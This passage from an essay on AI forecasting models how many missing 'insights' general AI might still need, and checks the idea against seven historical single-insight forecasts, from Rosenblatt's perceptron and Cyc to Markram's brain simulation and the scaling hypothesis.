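P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + ... + m^(n−1)/(n−1)!)
```

where m is the average number of insights in t years, here t divided by 10. Each term in the brackets, multiplied by e^(−m), is the chance that exactly 0, 1, 2 or more insights arrive, up to n − 1, which is one too few.

For twenty years, m is 2. The chance of no insight is 13.5%, of exactly one 27.1%, and of exactly two also 27.1%. If three are missing, the chance of getting too few is therefore 67.7%, which leaves 32.3% for success. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

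| Insights missing | Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 17 years | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 27 years | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 47 years | 0.4% | 5% |

Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years was reasonable if at most two insights were still needed, but it had a one in nineteen chance of coming true if five were needed.

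A missed deadline is also evidence about how many ideas were missing. Suppose someone in the 1960s thought it equally likely that one, three or five were missing. After twenty years without success, the formula changes the probabilities from 33% each to about 8% for one, 38% for three and 54% for five. Someone who kept assuming that only one idea was missing would have had to explain why nobody had found it in twenty years.

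### What the model leaves out

The work after the last insight takes time, as it did in Chicago. If that work takes ten years, the chance of success within twenty years falls from 86% to 63% when one insight is missing, and from 32% to 8% when three are missing.

A forecast that rests on one key insight also assumes that people can tell how many insights are missing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes this as a gap he had apparently not pointed to before. If the head of a leading company can add a requirement that late, there may be others that no one has listed yet.

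Even in hindsight, the number of insights depends on what counts as one. Training language models to reason at length before answering could count as a new idea or just as more training. Splitting each of three insights into two smaller ones that arrive twice as often leaves the average total wait at 30 years. But the chance of success within twenty years falls from 32% to 21%, because the total of six short waits varies less than the total of three long ones.

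The model also assumes that the insights come one after another, which is true if each depends on the one before. For example, nobody could count the neutrons from a split nucleus before Hahn and Strassmann had split one. If researchers can instead look for all the insights at once, and each takes a decade on average, the chance of finding three within twenty years is 65%, and the chance of finding five is 48%, compared with 5% if they must be found in sequence. The wait is shorter still if any one of several insights would be enough, although Armstrong and Sotala say that one would need good grounds to assume this.

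Insights may also arrive faster as more people look for them. If the rate starts at one per decade and doubles every ten years, the chance of at least three within twenty years is 81%, compared with 32% at a constant rate, and the chance of at least five is 43% instead of 5%. But the easiest ideas tend to come first, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of insights.

The table is useful for comparing forecasts that differ only in the number of missing insights, but not for predicting dates, because reasonable changes to the assumptions can multiply some of the chances by eight or more.

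### Models that count insights

The Median Group, a small research organization, published an interactive model of this kind. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's central assumption, that progress in AI "relies on accumulating insights" and that computing power alone will not be enough. The model starts from a list of past discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a 1997 design for networks that process sequences. In the model, discoveries accumulate at a constant rate, which the group estimated from the record since 1945. Users then estimate what share of the necessary insights people have already found.

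The forecast depends almost entirely on the share of insights already found. If the count had started at zero in 1945 and people had found half of them in the 80 years since, the rest would take another 80 years. If they had found nine-tenths, the rest would take about nine years, and if they had found only a tenth, 720. Users who don't want to pick a figure can use a Pareto distribution, which gives a lot of weight to the possibility that the share is small. With this distribution, Epoch AI reports the model's probability of transformative or general AI as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000.

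Epoch AI's staff gave this model a weight of 0.03 among five models, compared with 0.50 for one based on the computation needed to match the brain or its evolution. They thought the constant rate could be too optimistic if researchers had found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment sped up discovery. The assumption about computing power also looks weaker now. A model that counts only insights leaves out gains like those that Google's picture-patch network made from more data.

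Epoch AI also reviewed a model of whole brain emulation that requires several components, such as scanning, computing power and neuroscience. In this version, people work on all the components at once, and emulation arrives when the last one does. The model gives a 25% chance of emulation by 2050 and 88% by 2100, but it treats the components as independent, whereas better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

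People in the industry seem to reason informally in the same way. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who found that AI insiders think AGI needs several new discoveries but expect them to come, judging by the past rate. This fits a short timeline only if discoveries come quickly. If AGI needs three, they would have to arrive about every 22 months on average for the median wait to be five years.

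Redwood Research estimates that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend, at least for automating software engineering, happen "more like every 10 years than every couple of years". Ordinary advances are already part of the trend. If such breakthroughs happen once a decade, the chance of one between late 2025 and early 2027 is about one in eight. Redwood Research thought that AI as powerful as Anthropic had predicted for early 2027 would probably need one, and put the chance of such AI by then at about 6%. The two figures are compatible if about half of such breakthroughs would lead to AI that powerful that quickly.

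## How single-insight forecasts have fared

The same four questions apply to every forecast that rests on one key insight: what the insight was, who promised what and by when, what had happened by then, and whether the idea survived as part of something else. The seven cases below run from the perceptron in 1958 to the scaling of language models today. In each, supporters expected a single idea to solve most of the problem. The cases are all famous and are not a random sample of such forecasts, which limits what they can show.

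### The perceptron

Rosenblatt's insight was that a machine could learn to recognize things by adjusting its own connections. On 8 July 1958 the New York Times printed a wire-service report on a demonstration by the US Navy, which was paying for his research. The Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It gave no date for this, but hoped to finish the first perceptron that could read and write in about a year, for $100,000. It expected later ones to recognize people and translate speech instantly.

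Five days later the same newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. Rosenblatt (1958) himself announced in his laboratory's magazine that there would soon be a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", so the press was not solely to blame for such claims.

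The year passed without a machine that could read and write. The Mark I, which the laboratory showed to the public in 1960, learned to tell simple shapes and letters apart while a person corrected its mistakes. Phones now recognize faces and translate speech using networks that learn their weights from examples, so the idea has held up very well. But getting to those uses took more than fifty years and at least one more insight, a way to train networks with several layers.

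### One rule for all reasoning

In 1969 Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute used resolution, Robinson's single rule of inference, as a general reasoner that answered questions, planned a robot's actions and wrote small programs. Suppose that his kind of program knows two things:

- In the first situation, the monkey is at the door.
- If the monkey is at one place in any situation, walking to a second place produces a situation in which it is at the second place.

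The program contains no code for planning. To get a plan, a user asks it to prove that there is a situation in which the monkey is at the box. The program assumes there is no such situation and uses resolution to look for a contradiction. It finds one for the situation that results from walking from the door to the box, and the description of that situation is the plan.

No dated promise by Robinson or Green has come to light, so this case has no deadline. The expectation failed, partly because unguided resolution produces far too many expressions. Green's approach also needed statements of what each action leaves unchanged, for example that walking does not move the bananas. With ten actions and twenty kinds of fact, there can be up to 200 of these statements, and each adds to the expressions resolution can combine. STRIPS avoided them by assuming that everything an operator doesn't mention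 stays the same.

Resolution survived as a component of later systems. The Argonne program that settled the Robbins problem came out of this line of research. In the early 1970s Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski turned a restricted form of resolution into the basis of Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of logical statements.

### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Its insight was that logic programming, the approach behind Prolog, could link programs full of knowledge to machines with many processors. The planners wanted 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines managed perhaps 100,000. They also wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and about 90% accuracy.

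By 1992 the project had built machines with hundreds of processors that reached the low end of the target speed range. It had not produced the translation system, and manufacturers showed little interest in the hardware because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run logic programs well. The ministry gave the software away. Meeting the measurable speed target had brought the project no closer to a machine that understood language.

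The planners were right that AI would need many processors working at once. Today's AI chips have thousands of processing units, but they multiply numbers instead of drawing logical inferences. Logic programming is still used in small specialised fields.

### Cyc

The Japanese plan alarmed American companies, and a group of them set up a joint research laboratory, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in Austin, Texas. Lenat started Cyc there in 1984.

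Lenat's insight came from two earlier programs. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and used a few hundred rules of thumb to look for interesting new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computing time in half a dozen fields. Both made surprising discoveries but eventually stopped finding new ones. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he and Feigenbaum concluded that the programs had too little knowledge to keep learning. People learn things close to what they already know, so someone who knows little learns slowly.

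Lenat and Feigenbaum turned the knowledge principle into a forecast. People enter knowledge by hand at a roughly constant speed, but a program that learns by reading gets faster as it learns more, so they argued that reading must eventually overtake hand entry. They proposed three stages over three decades. People would first enter a broad stock of common sense. Then the program would learn mostly by reading, and once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would make its own discoveries.

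*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes how the team began by encoding a short encyclopedia article and then everything its writer had assumed readers knew. An article about coke, the fuel made from coal, did not need to mention that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, or that nobody would make coke unless it were worth more than what went into it. Another example was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To work out that Wellington outlived Napoleon, a program needs the fact that people can react to an event only while they are alive.

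A desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, the team expected to need about 150 person-years, within about ten years. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that all of common sense would take under a million *frames*, each of which holds a program's information about one concept. They checked this partly against an estimate from Minsky, who assumed that a person forms four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours before the age of 21, that makes 800,000 memories.

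In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected Cyc to grow from about half a million entries to ten times as many by mid-1990, and ten times as many again by the end of 1994. He predicted that at about that point it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly by itself, from online texts. He joked that the answer to the question in his title might be "September 1, 1994".

The date passed. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the project was "moving toward the transition point". Thirty years later the writer Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), concluded that the breakthrough had never come, despite Lenat's repeated predictions. The table compares the plans with the results:

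| Year of statement | Knowledge entered | Effort | Learning mostly by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 (plan) | Under 1 million frames | 200 person-years, $50 million | After about ten years |
| 1989 (plan) | About 50 million entries | Not stated | About the end of 1994 |
| 1995 (result) | About 1 million axioms | 100 person-years | Not yet |
| 2025 (Liu's estimate) | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Never |

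In 1995 a defender could fairly have said that the team had used only half of the planned labour, but by Liu's figures the project eventually used ten times the planned amount.

Frames, entries and axioms are different units, so the middle column does not show steady growth or decline. Lenat thought the exact numbers were a distraction. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single rule could state that any two are unrelated unless one is a special case of the other. Without that rule, the team would have needed up to a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Lenat was right that a clever rule is more useful than a long list, but this also meant that nobody could tell from Cyc's size how close it was to learning by itself.

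The team had a better measure, the number of new pieces of common sense each new article required. In 1985 each article required dozens, and Lenat and colleagues expected this to fall to about one for every ten articles. In 1989 Lenat reported that each new fact was taking less work to enter over time. This was progress on the first stage, but it is weak evidence of progress on the second, because a program can be easy for people to extend and still be unable to read.

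People were still extending Cyc by hand in 2016, when the company Lucid was selling the system's abilities to businesses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid's work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a question in ordinary language, but Lucid first had to add new information to the knowledge base.

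Lenat's reasoning combined two claims that fared very differently. The first is that the more a system knows, the faster it learns. Language models support this claim, because after training on a huge amount of text they can often learn a new task from a few examples, which an untrained network of the same size cannot do.

The second claim is that people must enter the first stock of knowledge by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes that they thought the real world would not grant. In 1995 Lenat gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the police. He argued that statistics about words could not settle such cases and that programs first needed to know something about police and demonstrators. Today's language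 models handle such sentences well, and whatever knowledge of police and demonstrators they have came from predicting words.

The second claim was reasonable in 1987, since no computer could then have trained such a model and little text was available in digital form. But Lenat was confident about the date as well as the idea. He wrote in 1995 that he had started the project "knowing we had little chance of success", which is hard to reconcile with the schedule he had published six years earlier.

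Lenat died on 31 August 2023. According to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*, he had hoped for a hybrid of Cyc and language models, and the idea still has supporters. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, a group of more than thirty researchers, write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a broad knowledge resource like Cyc persists in AI. So far, though, the leading language models have succeeded without such a resource.

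### Two theories of the brain

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot pocket computer, published *On Intelligence* in 2004. Building on an idea of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, he argued that the *neocortex*, the outer layer of the brain, uses one common procedure for seeing, hearing, language and planning, which is to remember sequences and use them to predict what comes next. If so, an engineer who understood that procedure could build intelligent machines without imitating the rest of the brain. Hawkins co-founded Numenta the next year to do this.

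Hawkins is not known to have made a forecast with a firm deadline. Numenta sold software that spotted unusual patterns in data such as server load, and later worked on making language models run faster. Its brain-inspired networks have not matched conventional ones on the tests most researchers use. Hawkins was right to stress prediction, and language models learn by predicting the next word. But they learn through backpropagation, which he thought the brain did not use, and the researchers who built them did not get the idea of predicting the next word from his theory.

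Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project to build a detailed software copy of brain tissue, neuron by neuron, from laboratory measurements. Fitzgerald (2006), in *Mind over matter*, quotes him as expecting that the project would "probably" outlive everybody. Three years later, on 22 July 2009, he told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain, and that "we can do it within 10 years". Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes a similar promise and reports that Markram called a rival's work a "hoax". The rival, Dharmendra Modha of IBM, had claimed to have simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. So the two men disagreed about what counts as a simulated brain, and whether Markram could keep his ten-year promise depended on that definition.

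In January 2013 the European Commission awarded Markram's Human Brain Project about a billion euros, to the dismay of many neuroscientists, as National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported. In 2019, when Markram's ten years were up, The Atlantic published *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*. The best-known result by then was a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

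Armstrong and Sotala had named whole brain emulation as the most convincing example of a goal that needs only effort. Markram's failure counts somewhat against this, since he had money and computers. But he lacked a map of how the neurons connect, and making one is itself a matter of effort. Researchers completed such a map for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons, only in 2024. The project left behind databases and software that neuroscientists use, but the full simulation is as distant as he had suggested in 2006.

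### Scaling

The *scaling hypothesis* is the claim that bigger neural networks, trained on more data with more computation, will carry AI most of the way to general intelligence. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed this hope. The best early evidence for it came in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how well language models of different sizes predicted text. The error fell smoothly, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computation, with no sign of stopping in the range they tested.

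OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern argued that neural networks go on "manifesting new abilities" as they grow, at costs that are trivial by global standards. Gwern was also surprised that such a large increase had not run into diminishing returns. Many others were unimpressed. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described how people had scoffed at the expense of training GPT-3 for moderate gains in test scores, and cited one response titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Gwern wrote in 2022 that the hypothesis "holds up".

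These statements have no deadline, and the smooth curve does not provide one. The curve predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but nobody knows in advance what an 11% smaller error will enable a model to do. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* makes this point and instead uses the scores of the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper to project how larger models would do on each test. This extrapolation is more careful than the general claim, but it can only cover tests that already exist.

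Others did give dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, based mainly on the growth of computation and data. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. Three months later Sam Altman wrote that deep learning had "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days from then is late 2032).

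None of these central dates has arrived, so the forecasts can only be judged by progress so far, which has been very fast. METR's first study of the subject, in 2025, estimated that GPT-3 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about nine seconds. By May 2026 METR's figure for the best model was 16 hours or more, over 6,000 times as long. The scores in planning and research mathematics rose just as steeply. Legg's forecast of 2028 looks far more reasonable now than it did to most of his colleagues in 2011.

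But the recipe changed along the way. Until 2024, most of the gains came from larger networks and more text, along with training on people's ratings of the answers. In December of that year Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest champions of scaling, told a conference that "pre-training as we know it will end", because there is only one internet to learn from. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI's own figures allow a rough comparison on a set of difficult school competition problems in mathematics:

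| Model | What distinguished it | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Earlier general model | 9% |
| GPT-4.5 | Much larger | 37% |
| o3-mini | Small, trained with rewards to reason at length | 87% |

Size helped a good deal, but reinforcement learning helped a small model much more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It trained one network further by rewarding correct answers, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. The network's score on the same kind of problem rose from about 16% to over 70%, without any increase in its size or additional text to learn from.

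Whether this counts as a further insight depends on what the forecaster had assumed. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Samuel's program and AlphaZero both learned from their own play. It also improves with more computation, so a supporter can say that researchers merely found something else to scale. That is right in the general sense of Sutton's bitter lesson. But someone who planned in 2020 to reach today's results with more text and larger networks would have needed a different plan by 2024. Nobody had shown in 2020 that rewards for correct answers could teach a language model to reason at such length, and getting there took several years and some failures. For someone with that plan, it was a new insight, though a smaller one than the method for training several layers, which the perceptron had lacked.

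Tools are a weaker candidate. A model that can run a program or search the web makes fewer arithmetic mistakes and has newer information, but connecting programs to other programs is as old as computing. Much of the work is training the model to use the tools well, and the same reinforcement learning does that.

Long-running agents, which work for hours on one task, are harder to classify. They depend on the model's reasoning and on software that decides what the model keeps in view, such as the harness that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. This software has so far improved in small steps, so it looks like a matter of effort. But if agents need lasting learning from experience, as Sutton believes, that may well take another insight, and the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would leave little time for it.

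The forecasters differ in how much of this they allowed for. Aschenbrenner counted three sources of progress: more computation, more efficient methods, and what he called "unhobbling", which included reasoning step by step and using tools. Because his forecast also left room for new improvements, it is less likely to be wrong than a claim that size alone is enough, which does not describe how the leading models improved after 2024. The broader claim that general learning methods and growing computation will produce most of the progress in AI is doing better than any other idea in these seven cases.

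### What seven cases can show

| Case | Deadline | By the deadline | The idea now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | About 1959, for reading and writing | Missed | At the centre of AI |
| Resolution | None found | Does not apply | Part of theorem provers and Prolog |
| Fifth Generation | 1992 | Speed roughly met, language goals missed | Logic programming in small fields |
| Cyc | About the end of 1994 | Missed | Learning does speed up with knowledge, but hand entry proved unnecessary |
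| Hawkins | None found | Does not apply | Prediction is central, by a different route |
| Markram | 2019 | Missed | Tools and databases for neuroscience |
| Scaling | 2027 and later | Not yet due | Used in all leading language models |

Four of the deadlines have passed, and none of those four forecasts came true in full. Four cases are little evidence about how often such forecasts succeed. If half of them came true, all four would miss about 6% of the time, and if one in five came true, all four would miss about 41% of the time.

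People remember failed forecasts more than successful ones, which weakens the evidence further. A bold promise that fails makes a good story, and critics of AI have collected such promises for decades, while a successful forecast soon looks like ordinary engineering. If half of all single-insight forecasts succeeded but failures were five times as likely to become famous, five out of six famous cases would be failures, and four famous cases chosen at random would all be failures 48% of the time.

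At least one such forecast was a famous near-success. In 1990 the builders of Deep Thought, the chess machine that preceded Deep Blue, wrote in Scientific American that their next machine might beat the world champion as early as 1992. They based this forecast on search speed. Deep Blue did so in 1997, five years late, after they had also added a great deal of chess knowledge. This type of forecast would look much better in a list that started from computer chess instead of from broken promises.

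The last column has the opposite bias. People remember the perceptron partly because neural networks came back, whereas ideas that left no trace rarely get into histories. It is also easy for an idea to count as having survived, since any idea as broad as "prediction matters" will turn up somewhere in a successful system. So the survival of all seven ideas in some form does not show that most key insights survive.

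These cases help show how a forecast can go wrong while the people who made it believe they are on schedule. The last three projects to miss their deadlines could each count something: inferences per second in Japan, entries in Cyc, and simulated neurons in Lausanne. The counts went up, but they measured what people had put into the system rather than what it could do. Deep Thought's builders could instead use its results against human players to estimate how far they had to go. Scaling can be measured both ways. A model's size is an input and its score on a test of unfamiliar problems is a result, so a supporter who cites only the growth in computation is repeating the mistake.
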